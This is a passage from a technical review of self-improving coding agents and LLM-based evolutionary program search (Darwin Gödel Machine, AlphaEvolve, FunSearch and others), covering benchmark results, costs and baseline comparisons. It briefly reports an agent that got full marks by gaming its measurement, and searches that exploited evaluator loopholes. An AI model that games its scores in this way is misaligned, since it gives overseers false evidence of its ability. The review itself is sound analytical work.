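The best agent's score is also likely to be too high on tasks that helped to select it. To check this on Polyglot, the team tested the first and best agents on the whole benchmark, where the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. This gain of 16.5 points is about two thirds of the gain on the subset. The 50.0% score on SWE-bench, however, was measured on tasks used in the search, and the first 60 of those all come from two projects, Django and Sphinx.

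A competent engineer might have suggested these edits. One gave the file tool a command to replace a specific piece of text, and many later agents descended from the agent that introduced it. Others let the agent view part of a file, make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best, or take earlier attempts into account. On SWE-bench, the resulting agent did about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, but worse than the best closed products. On Polyglot, it clearly beat Aider, a coding assistant that people had been tuning for over a year.

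To test whether the improvements were specific to one model, the team ran other models in the evolved SWE-bench scaffold on 200 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 19.0% in the first agent to 59.5% in the evolved one, and o3-mini rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. The gains were much smaller for the scaffold evolved on Polyglot, where o3-mini had done the test tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 32.0% to 33.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count this as generalisation, but gains of about one point hardly support that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did better in the first agent than o3-mini did in the evolved one, so perhaps many of the Polyglot edits fixed problems that only o3-mini had.

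Transfer between benchmarks was uneven too. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, while the agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the first agent's 20.0%. Transfer between programming languages worked better. An agent evolved only on Polyglot's Python tasks did about as well on the other languages as one evolved on all the languages.

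One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while each reduced version cost about $10,000. Much of the money went on testing. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so testing 41 agents at that rate would cost more than $14,000. Testing one agent on 60 Polyglot tasks cost $5.

### What the loop could not change

Above all, the loop could not change the language model's weights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the edits and solved the SWE-bench tasks with the same weights in round 80 as in round 1. An edit could change what the model read, which tools it had and how many attempts it made. Zhang and colleagues mention agents that rewrite their own training scripts as future work, and say that training a model would have needed too much computation.

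The agents also could not edit the parent-selection formula, the admission rule, the benchmarks, the pass marks for each stage, or o1 and its prompt. They ran in an isolated sandbox with time limits and no internet access.

Of the six parts of an evolutionary loop, people therefore set the starting material, the search space, the fitness criterion and the rule for choosing parents. Machines produced the variation, though o1 worked from a long prompt that specified what kind of improvement to look for. The team made no release decision in the ordinary sense, since it did not deploy any evolved agent in real software development. Human control of the criterion did not prevent every surprise. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* acknowledges that, in a side experiment with a different score, an agent got full marks by gaming the measurement.

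### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI helped produce the Verified subset in 2024, but in February 2026 it recommended that developers stop using the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark). Most of these flaws were in the tests. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one test called for a function named get_annotation, which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

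The other problem was that some of the answers were in the models' training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task, and for some tasks all three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description. The tasks and their solutions come from public code, which AI developers routinely use as training data. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks contained errors, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

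The flawed tests matter less for the Darwin Gödel Machine than for current models, because they cap the score somewhere above 80%, which hardly affects an agent that solves half the tasks. Memorised answers are a more serious concern. The three examples of memorisation that OpenAI printed are all among the 200 tasks that the search used. OpenAI did not test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is older than the models it did test, so how much that model had memorised is unknown.

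Still, the first and last agents used the same frozen model, so memory alone cannot explain a rise from 20% to 50%, and the scaffold must have helped. But memory could have inflated the gain if better tools mostly helped the model finish tasks whose answers it half remembered, so the 50% is weak evidence of how the agent would do on unfamiliar code. Comparisons with later systems that use newer models are even weaker evidence, since those models have probably seen more of the answers. Zhang and colleagues thought Polyglot was less likely to be in the training data, which is a reason to give more weight to the rise from 14.2% to 30.7% on that benchmark.

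### Other ways to choose parents

A month before the Darwin Gödel Machine appeared, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison published a simpler system, SICA, in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025). It tests each version on benchmarks and always has the best one make the next edit. One sub-agent reads the archive and proposes an improvement, and another writes it. SICA also takes cost and speed into account. According to the survey *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it went from 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench tasks over 15 rounds, adding a smarter editor and tools for finding where a program defines a function. With only 50 tasks, the standard error of the final score is about 7 points. Zhang and colleagues imitated SICA's rule in a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that always edits the best agent. It scored about 10 points lower than their full system, so the two papers give conflicting evidence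 on how much the choice of parent matters.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wang and colleagues (including Schmidhuber), chooses parents by pooling the test results of each agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. The pooled result measures how good the agent is at producing improvements. If an agent solved 12 of 30 tasks and its two children solved 18 and 21 of 30, its clade solved 51 of 90, or 57%. The agent would rank above a childless agent that solved 15 of 30, even though it solved fewer tasks itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, having two children would instead cut the agent's weight in parent selection to a third. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also adds some randomness to the choice, with more for clades that have few results, so that new agents have a chance of being chosen.

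Several 2026 systems let lineages learn from each other. In Group-Evolving Agents, agents from different branches edit themselves together, which *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) compares to crossover. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reuses one lineage's work records and results in other lineages. The Red Queen Gödel Machine adds a reviewing agent that judges each solution before the full test, and evolves the reviewer along with the coding agent. This moves part of the evaluator inside the loop, although the Polyglot test remains outside it. Live-SWE-agent, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places in the same line of research, changes its own tools while working on a task.

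Reported scores have risen steadily. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and 78.3% for the Mendel Gödel Machine, also on 60 tasks. The Mendel Gödel Machine also reached 93.3% on Polyglot. The scores don't establish which method is best, because each team used a different language model. The Mendel Gödel Machine ran on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much newer model than those used in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

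### Letting agents edit the editing procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on a diagnosis prompt that people wrote for programming tasks. Its design also assumes that an agent needs the same skill to solve the test tasks as to edit its own code. This is plausible for programming but not for most other work, since getting better at writing poetry, for example, does not make an agent better at changing its own code.

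Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed both restrictions. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program. Because the meta agent can edit itself, the system can also change how it makes improvements. The researchers ran each experiment five times and reported medians.

The new version did about as well as the old one on Polyglot. Its score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7% in 80 rounds, while the original's rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The more interesting tests were outside programming: predicting whether a conference had accepted a machine-learning paper, and writing the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. For the robot, walking forward was the practice task and raising the body as high as possible was the final test.

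| System | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Same, with instructions rewritten by hand for the task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, meta agent frozen | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The original system failed at both tasks until people rewrote its instructions, so much of its performance depended on those instructions. Hyperagents matched the hand-customised version without such help. Its medians are higher, but the differences are not statistically significant. In paper review, the first agent scored 0.0 only because it gave its answer in the wrong format, so part of the later gain came from learning the format.

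The team then tested whether the meta agents had learned something general by giving them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds, the original meta agent produced a median improvement of zero. Meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards produced a large improvement, most of which came from the transferred meta agent rather than the transferred task agent. These evolved meta agents had added features such as a permanent memory and a way to track which versions did well.

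The language model, the tasks and the evaluation stayed fixed throughout. The rule for choosing parents also stayed fixed in the main experiments, but in an appendix Zhang and colleagues describe preliminary attempts to let the system change it. They say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Reruns on newer models

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports the fairest comparison so far. The team, which also includes Schmidhuber, reran the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines from the same first agent with the same newer models. The searches used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI now recommends. The team then froze the resulting agents and tested them on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot tasks that were not used in the searches.

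They also tried their own system, ELITE, which does not test its agents on any tasks during the search. In each of ten rounds, the language model proposes seven improvements and builds each one separately from the same parent. A script checks that the seven children still run. The model then reads their code and writes a single new agent that combines the parts that fit together. If the new agent fails a stricter check that it runs, ELITE keeps the parent. The figures below are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged over three runs.

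| Agent | SWE-bench Pro, % | SWE-bench Verified, % | Polyglot, % | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 4.9 | $8 |

Both older systems gained more than 25 points on the tasks they searched on and almost nothing on the other two benchmarks. This suggests that much of what they found was specific to those 60 tasks, in contrast to the doubling on Polyglot that Zhang and colleagues reported for their SWE-bench agent. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, both older systems gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and the Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 8 on Polyglot, but these were single runs. ELITE's lead on the other two benchmarks is also modest. Scores from single runs are all multiples of 2%, so those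 test sets probably have 50 tasks each, and the 8-point lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Verified would be four tasks.

A variant of ELITE tested the seven children on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the top scorer. The variant reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, but only 70.0% and 62.0% on the other two benchmarks. This was one run, but it fits the same pattern, in which selecting on a benchmark raised the score on that benchmark more than it improved the agent. One remedy is to judge rewrites on tasks that the search cannot see. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* describes a system called AIDE² that does this.

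No score affects what the next ELITE agent inherits, so ELITE falls outside the narrow count. The only selection left is the check that an agent still works. Without that check, the average over the three benchmarks was 52.0%, lower than the first agent's 62.7%. In one run that Ren and colleagues examined afterwards, six of the first seven children scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, and the other scored 3.3%. Nearly any working edit to the bare first agent thus brought most of the eventual gain.

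Replacing the model apparently raised scores more than evolving the scaffold had. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the unedited first agent scored 64.0% on both SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. The Darwin Gödel Machine, using older models, needed 80 rounds to reach 50.0% and 30.7% respectively. However, the task subsets differ, and the newer model may have memorised more answers.

Scaffolds can still matter. Ren and colleagues also started ELITE from mini-swe-agent, an established open-source scaffold, with the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5. The agent's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 71.7% to 83.3%, or seven more tasks out of 60, and it gained 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6 on Polyglot.

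## Experiments on evolving algorithms with language models

Self-editing agents are hard to score because programming tasks measure an agent's skill only roughly. Algorithm discovery mostly avoids this difficulty. The loop evolves code for one precisely stated problem, and a computer can often check the answer exactly. Google DeepMind built FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the two systems that most later work in this area imitates.

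### FunSearch and the cap set problem

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, looked for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Their main example was the cap set problem, which concerns lists of $n$ digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of such lists in which no three add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. With two digits there are nine lists, and the largest cap set has four of them, such as 00, 01, 10 and 11. With eight digits there are 6,561 lists and far too many collections to try. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six digits.

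FunSearch evolved one function in a program that builds cap sets, and people wrote the rest. The program starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the list with the highest priority, as long as it doesn't break the rule. The evolved function assigns the priorities, and its starting version gave every list the same value. If the program breaks ties in numerical order, it uses that starting version to build a set of all the lists made of 0s and 1s, which is 256 lists with eight digits.

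In each round, FunSearch took two programs from the archive, sorted them by score, labelled them version 0 and version 1, and had a language model write the next version. The model was Codey, which Google had trained on code but not on these problems. The team chose a fast model over a better one and drew about a million samples. To keep the programs varied, they split the archive into separate populations, called islands, that evolved independently. FunSearch periodically discarded the worse half of the islands and restarted each from a copy of a top program on a surviving island.

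The best program produced a cap set of 512 eight-digit lists, beating the previous record of 496. The team could read this program and simplify it by hand into an explicit construction. Reading the code helped even more on a related question, how fast the largest cap sets grow as $n$ increases. FunSearch first raised the lower bound on this growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed that the evolved function treated certain groups of positions alike, and limiting the search to sets with that symmetry raised the bound to about 2.220. The best upper bound is 2.756, so most of the gap remains.

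Peran and colleagues point out that only 4 of 140 independent runs found the 512-list set. If every run has the same chance of success, it takes about 80 runs to have a 90% chance of finding the set at least once. The record is secure, since anyone can check the 512 lists. But a single failed run is weak evidence that such a system can't solve a problem, and a fair comparison between two systems may need many runs of each.

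### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, described a more general successor that needs far fewer samples.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | one function of up to 20 lines | whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | any |
| Time to test a candidate | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
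| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
| Effect of a better language model | none | better results |
| Material in the prompt | earlier programs | earlier programs, test results and background material |
| Scores | one | several at once |

The user supplies the evaluator and a complete starting program, which can be very crude. Comment markers in the program show which blocks the loop may change, and the rest stays fixed. The user can also add instructions, equations or whole research papers to the prompt.

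The white paper illustrates the loop with a program that trains an image classifier, a network that names what is in a picture. AlphaEvolve's archive supplies a parent program whose classifier gets 86.2% of the images right and, for inspiration, an earlier program that got 79.6%. The prompt contains both programs with their scores, the rules for writing edits and a request for a new idea.

AlphaEvolve then sends the prompt to one of two language models. Gemini 2.0 Flash is faster and writes most of the candidates, while Gemini 2.0 Pro writes fewer but better ones. In the example, the model writes a comment that the parent network has only three main blocks of layers. Its edits increase the number to six and change the training method to discourage large weights. Each edit contains the exact lines to remove and their replacements, so the model doesn't have to rewrite the whole file. AlphaEvolve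 applies the edits to a copy of the parent to create the child.

The child first runs on a small scale, which exposes crashes using little computing. It then goes through increasingly difficult tests, and testing stops if it does poorly on any of them. Suppose a full test takes 100 hours of computing and a one-hour test is enough to reject 90% of candidates. Testing 1,000 candidates then takes 11,000 hours instead of 100,000. If the child does well, it enters the database with its scores and can become a parent or an inspiration in later rounds.

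The white paper describes the database only in outline. It combines islands with MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each kind, much as CycleQD kept the best model in each cell of its grid. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), programs can be sorted into kinds by features such as length and complexity. Google also sells AlphaEvolve as a cloud service, and Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* lists the states that each candidate passes through, starting with an entry that records its parents. The search therefore records each candidate's lineage, but outsiders can use that record to trace deployed code only if the developer keeps and discloses it.

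People set most of the six parts of this loop, but two optional features let language models do some of the work. A model can suggest additions to its own instructions, and these additions evolve in a separate database. A model can also grade qualities that are hard to express as a formula, such as a program's simplicity, and this grade can count towards the program's fitness.

### Multiplying matrices with fewer steps

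The usual method of multiplying two 2×2 matrices (grids of numbers) takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. A 4×4 matrix is also a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Larger matrices allow more levels, and the saving grows with each one.

Finding such a method amounts to solving the equation

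$$\mathcal{T} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathbf{u}_r \otimes \mathbf{v}_r \otimes \mathbf{w}_r,$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is a fixed three-dimensional array that encodes the rules of matrix multiplication. Each term of the sum stands for one multiplication. The vector $\mathbf{u}_r$ says which entries of the first matrix to add together, $\mathbf{v}_r$ does the same for the second matrix, and $\mathbf{w}_r$ says where in the answer to put their product. The number of terms, $R$, is the number of multiplications.

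Novikov and colleagues started with an ordinary program that picks a value of $R$ and adjusts the vectors step by step until the sum comes close to $\mathcal{T}$. AlphaEvolve evolved this program, not the vectors. The evaluator ran each version from many random starting points and recorded the lowest $R$ it reached and how often. It also rounded the entries to whole or half numbers, so solutions had to be exact. The version that succeeded on 4×4 matrices took 15 successive edits, which added random noise to the search and a penalty for entries that were not whole or half numbers.

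AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. For ordinary number systems, nobody had beaten 49 in the 56 years since Strassen with a method that also works when the entries are themselves matrices, though some methods without this property use fewer. AlphaEvolve beat the best known method for 14 of the matrix sizes it attempted. For example, it cut the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×6 matrix from 93 to 90. For 3×3 and 5×5 matrices, it only equalled the records of 23 and 93.

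*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calculates that applying the 4×4 result repeatedly multiplies two $N \times N$ matrices with a number of multiplications that grows as about $N^{2.792}$, compared with about $N^{2.807}$ for Strassen's method. For matrices 4,096 wide, that is about 12% fewer multiplications. The practical benefit is smaller, because complex multiplications take more work than real ones. Theorists also know of methods with exponents below 2.4, but these are faster only for matrices too large to use in practice. The result is therefore important mainly because it settled a question that had been open for decades.

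### Fifty open problems, and which parts of the system helped

The team also applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. Most of the new results were on problems that the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao had suggested. Many of the gains were tiny, such as improving the bound in a problem by Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924. AlphaEvolve also found an arrangement in 11 dimensions in which 593 spheres touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, one more than the previous record.

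In most of these searches, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that look for solutions. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. This suits problems where checking a candidate takes almost no time, because a single slow call to a language model can produce a program that checks millions of candidates. A program that makes big, rough improvements scores well at the beginning but poorly once the best solution is nearly optimal, when careful fine-tuning works better. The final solutions often came from several programs used in turn.

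Novikov and colleagues tested which features mattered by removing them one at a time on matrix multiplication and the touching-spheres problem, with three runs per setting. On both problems, results got worse when they left out the background material or replaced evolution with repeated requests to improve the original program. On matrix multiplication, results also got worse when they used only a small language model, left out the evolving instructions, or allowed only one function to change. The team tested only two problems, both of which it chose. The version without evolution was also a weak comparison, because every attempt started from the same basic program and improvements did not carry over.

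### What mathematicians contributed

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and a fourth author (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported failures as well as successes. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. Preparing a problem took a few hours on average.

How the mathematicians framed a problem made a large difference. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. A score that counts touching pairs gives no credit for two cylinders that almost touch, so it doesn't guide the search towards a solution. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster. Some searches also found loopholes in the evaluator. For instance, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks it only at certain points, a candidate can dip below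 zero between them.

A hint could greatly improve AlphaEvolve's results, as it did for Nikodym sets. These are sets of points in a grid where each coordinate has $q$ possible values. Every point in the grid must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and the aim is to make the set small. For two-dimensional grids where $q$ is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve without hints found sets that left out on the order of $q \log q$ of the $q^2$ points. The mathematicians then ran the search again, telling AlphaEvolve only that a set leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ points was possible, and it found such sets. For $q = 10{,}201$, ignoring constants, that means leaving out roughly eleven times as many points. The hint came from known mathematics, so AlphaEvolve didn't have to discover the target itself.

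Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem, and they attribute the best results to combining human expertise with computing power. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), another account of how mathematicians use AlphaEvolve, describes experts working for months to discover which constraints and rewards led to valid solutions. The two papers need not conflict, since a first run can take hours to set up, while finding out what is missing from the evaluator takes much longer.

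People and other AI systems also worked on what the search produced. For Kakeya sets, which must contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a general construction in three dimensions. Google's Deep Think, a reasoning model, wrote a proof, and AlphaProof turned it into a form a computer could check. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians checked it by hand. For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, Tao and his colleagues simplified AlphaEvolve's complicated construction, used ideas from probability, and found a better one themselves.

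The searches could also be cheap. On a problem about functions that overlap with copies of themselves, a cheap language model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but beat the published bound for a few dollars. The same model failed to find the most elaborate Nikodym sets. Mixing in some cheaper models occasionally gave better results than using only expensive ones, perhaps because it produced more varied ideas.

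Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve does best on problems that existing ideas could solve if someone took the time to find the right combination. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that require deep new insights.

### Open versions and newer results

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, and Google has also used the system on its own infrastructure, so outsiders can check many of its answers but cannot rerun the searches. Peran and colleagues propose that researchers label results that come from closed systems and, for open systems, report all runs, not only the best one.

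Several groups have built open alternatives to AlphaEvolve. OpenEvolve reimplements its general design. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve tries to use fewer samples by rejecting new programs that are too similar to earlier ones and sending more requests to whichever language models have been giving the best results. It reached record results on some tasks with as few as 150 samples. The system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) evolves separate populations of programs, called islands, and mixes ideas from several programs. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems. Its developers also ran OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve with the same settings and budget, and CodeEvolve beat them on 6 of the 9.

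SeaEvo (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is an add-on for such systems. Two programs can look different and still use the same idea, so SeaEvo has the language model describe its strategy in words before it writes any code, and sorts the archive into five groups of similar strategies. For each new program, it shows the model two earlier strategies, one from the parent's own group and one from another group. It favours programs that solve test cases the parent fails, as M2N2 did when it matched parent models. The prompt includes only the descriptions and scores of these two programs, not their code, which makes that part of the prompt 10 to 100 times shorter. Every ten rounds, the model also summarises which strategies still work, which have stopped improving and which remain underexplored.

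Luo and colleagues added this to OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, running each setting three times for 100 rounds. Results improved in most settings, by an average of 20.6% across four tasks in computer systems. The largest gains came on these open-ended tasks, which allowed very different strategies. One run on the Prism task scored three times as high, but a single best run is poor evidence of typical results. Other systems, including EvoX and Janus, also evolve the selection rule or the evaluator.

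These loops keep producing new mathematics. By the time of the 67-problem study, further work had already improved on some of the records from AlphaEvolve's white paper. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used a system based on OpenEvolve to look for grids with as many 1s as possible that avoid certain patterns. Such records show that the loops can find good solutions, but not whether another method would have found them with the same budget.

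### Doubts about evolution as the search method

In the earliest criticism, *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (Davis, 2024) argued that FunSearch's contribution to mathematics was not unusually great and that other uses of AI in mathematics looked more promising. AlphaEvolve's wider range of results partly answers this criticism. However, according to the 67-problem study, most of AlphaEvolve's discoveries were within reach of known techniques, which partly supports Davis's view.

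Another objection is that evolution makes poor use of the evidence, because a score alone does not show why a program failed. A scientist predicts what a change will do and learns from the difference between the prediction and the result. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built an agent to work more like this. It had to write down a hypothesis and a numerical prediction before changing the code, then explain the outcome. When it stopped making progress, a second agent suggested a new way of looking at the problem.

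Smith tested it on a problem in genetics, finding the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. At first the agent made no accepted improvement in 49 consecutive runs. Smith then replaced the artificial test data with real data and fixed a fault that had been deleting the detailed feedback, among other changes. The agent then wrote a program called DALE, which ran 11 times faster than STREME, a standard tool, and beat it on 88 of 132 proteins. The measure was the probability of scoring a real binding sequence above a shuffled one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. DALE averaged 0.842 and STREME 0.803.

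Smith then asked whether the scientific method had made the difference. In a preregistered experiment, ten versions of the loop competed with a baseline that drew separate programs from the same model with the same prompt. Seven of the ten versions did no better than the baseline, and the full scientific procedure did worse, although it used seven to eight times as much text. The best version had almost no structure, with a prompt containing only the problem, the required input and output, and the previous attempt. On a separate genetic benchmark, the best program from any loop and the best from the baseline scored within 0.002 of each other.

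Smith concludes that the progress came from sampling, selection and recombining what the model already knew, and that AlphaEvolve and similar systems were therefore right to rely on populations and outside tests. The experiment is clear evidence against the elaborate procedure on this problem, but weaker evidence for evolution. If separate samples do as well as most loops, inheritance between rounds may also add little. The winning version showed the model its previous attempt, so it had some inheritance but no population. Smith also used only one language model, GLM-4.7, and mainly one problem. The model may have already memorized good solutions to that problem.

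Another alternative is to train the model on the target problem, so that the search changes the model's weights as well as the programs. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers* cites TTT-Discover as an example. AlphaEvolve is simpler to run because it can use any language model without changing its weights. Neither AlphaEvolve's ablations nor Smith's experiment included a comparison with this kind of training. Given Smith's result, plain sampling is the first alternative to rule out, as other researchers have since tried to do for ShinkaEvolve.

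## Controlled tests of whether the evolutionary part matters

The natural control for an evolutionary loop is best-of-many sampling with the same language model and evaluator. If the control does as well, as it did against most of Smith's loops, the loop's success is weak evidence that evolution in Lewontin's sense produced the result. The loop would still belong in the narrow count, but its user could get equally good results from the control.

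Plain sampling is a strong baseline for evolutionary search. If one program in 200 is good enough, a single sample almost always fails, but 200 independent samples include at least one good program 63% of the time, and 1,000 samples do so more than 99% of the time. Developers often skip this comparison. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, mention an audit of 27 systems that evolve code or settings for recommendation and ranking. None had been compared, on an equal budget, with random search or with edits that always start from the original.

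### Two simple baselines

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran two such controls against ShinkaEvolve in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They had little reason to be unfair to it, since Risi works at Sakana AI, which built ShinkaEvolve, and Gideoni did part of the study as an intern there.

Independent sampling uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate up to 2,000 programs, each from the task description alone, and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran without errors, and adds them and their scores to the prompt for the next 20. It starts over from scratch after ten generations.

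Sequential sampling therefore has inheritance but almost no selection. Every program that runs is equally likely to be picked as a parent, whatever its quality. The model may favour the best of the three examples it is given, but the procedure fails Lewontin's second condition and so falls outside the narrow count.

The team tested the methods on nine mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve's white paper. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models, prompts with little expert knowledge, and a budget of $20 per problem, which was enough for 500 to 800 rounds of ShinkaEvolve. The table includes AlphaEvolve's published results for reference, though its budget is unknown and probably much higher.

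| Problem | Better if | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's overlap problem | lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
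| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Spacing of 16 points | lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions | higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Packing 26 circles | higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

All three methods tied on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and lost on five, while sequential sampling won four and lost three. So independent sampling, the simplest control, did not quite keep up with ShinkaEvolve, but sequential sampling, which has inheritance but no score-based choice of parents, did. Both controls were also faster, taking one to three hours per problem against about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

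Running all three methods cost more than $70 per problem, so the team ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each problem. Several of the differences are so small that another run could easily reverse them.

Gideoni and colleagues found much the same outside mathematics. On ten optimisation problems from programming contests, with 50 programs per problem, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a search system designed for such competitions, on six. Independent sampling did so on only two, even though the team had added a step that debugged each program until it ran.

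### How much the formulation matters

The uncertainty inequality helps to explain why such different methods got such similar scores. Take a function $f$ and let $A(f)$ be the distance from zero beyond which $f$ is never negative. Its Fourier transform $\hat{f}$ describes the same function as a mixture of waves. For functions that meet certain conditions, the product $A(f)\,A(\hat{f})$ cannot fall below some constant. Nobody knows that constant exactly, but any suitable function that gives a small product lowers the upper bound on it. Mathematicians had searched among functions of the form

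$$f(x) = \sum_{n=0}^{N} \alpha_n H_{4n}(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x)\, e^{-\pi x^2},$$

where the $H_{4n}$ are standard polynomials and the search chooses the weights $\alpha_n$. With $N = 3$ they reached 0.3523. AlphaEvolve kept this formulation and reached 0.3521, as did ShinkaEvolve and both baselines.

Gideoni and colleagues then rescaled the polynomials so that rounding errors caused fewer problems, and raised $N$ to 7, which allowed a larger class of functions. For the same $20, all three methods found a bound of 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound by about 0.0039, roughly twenty times the improvement from searching within the old one. The search loop could not have made this change, because the formulation is part of the evaluator.

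On three other problems, the team did the reverse and shrank the search space. When no circle could have a radius above 0.1, for example, all three methods packed circles with radii totalling 2.514, compared with about 2.636 without that cap. The drop was predictable, since a smaller space can hardly give better results, but it is informative that all three methods reached practically the same limit. This agrees with the experience of the mathematicians who tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. They found that a better-shaped score or a single hint could decide whether a search succeeded.

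Hints in the prompt can also distort comparisons between systems. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles includes the best known result, advice to put larger circles near the centre and smaller ones at the edges, and a suggestion to use a particular software library. ShinkaEvolve found its published packing in three out of three runs with this prompt and in one out of three with a plain prompt. With so few runs, a difference at least this large in favour of the hints would occur about one time in five even if the prompt had no effect. Stronger evidence is that the same hints made both baselines slightly worse, perhaps because ShinkaEvolve's developers had written them to prevent ShinkaEvolve's own mistakes. When two published systems used different prompts, the difference in their scores may therefore be due more to the prompts than to the search.

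### Scaffolds that lost to a majority vote

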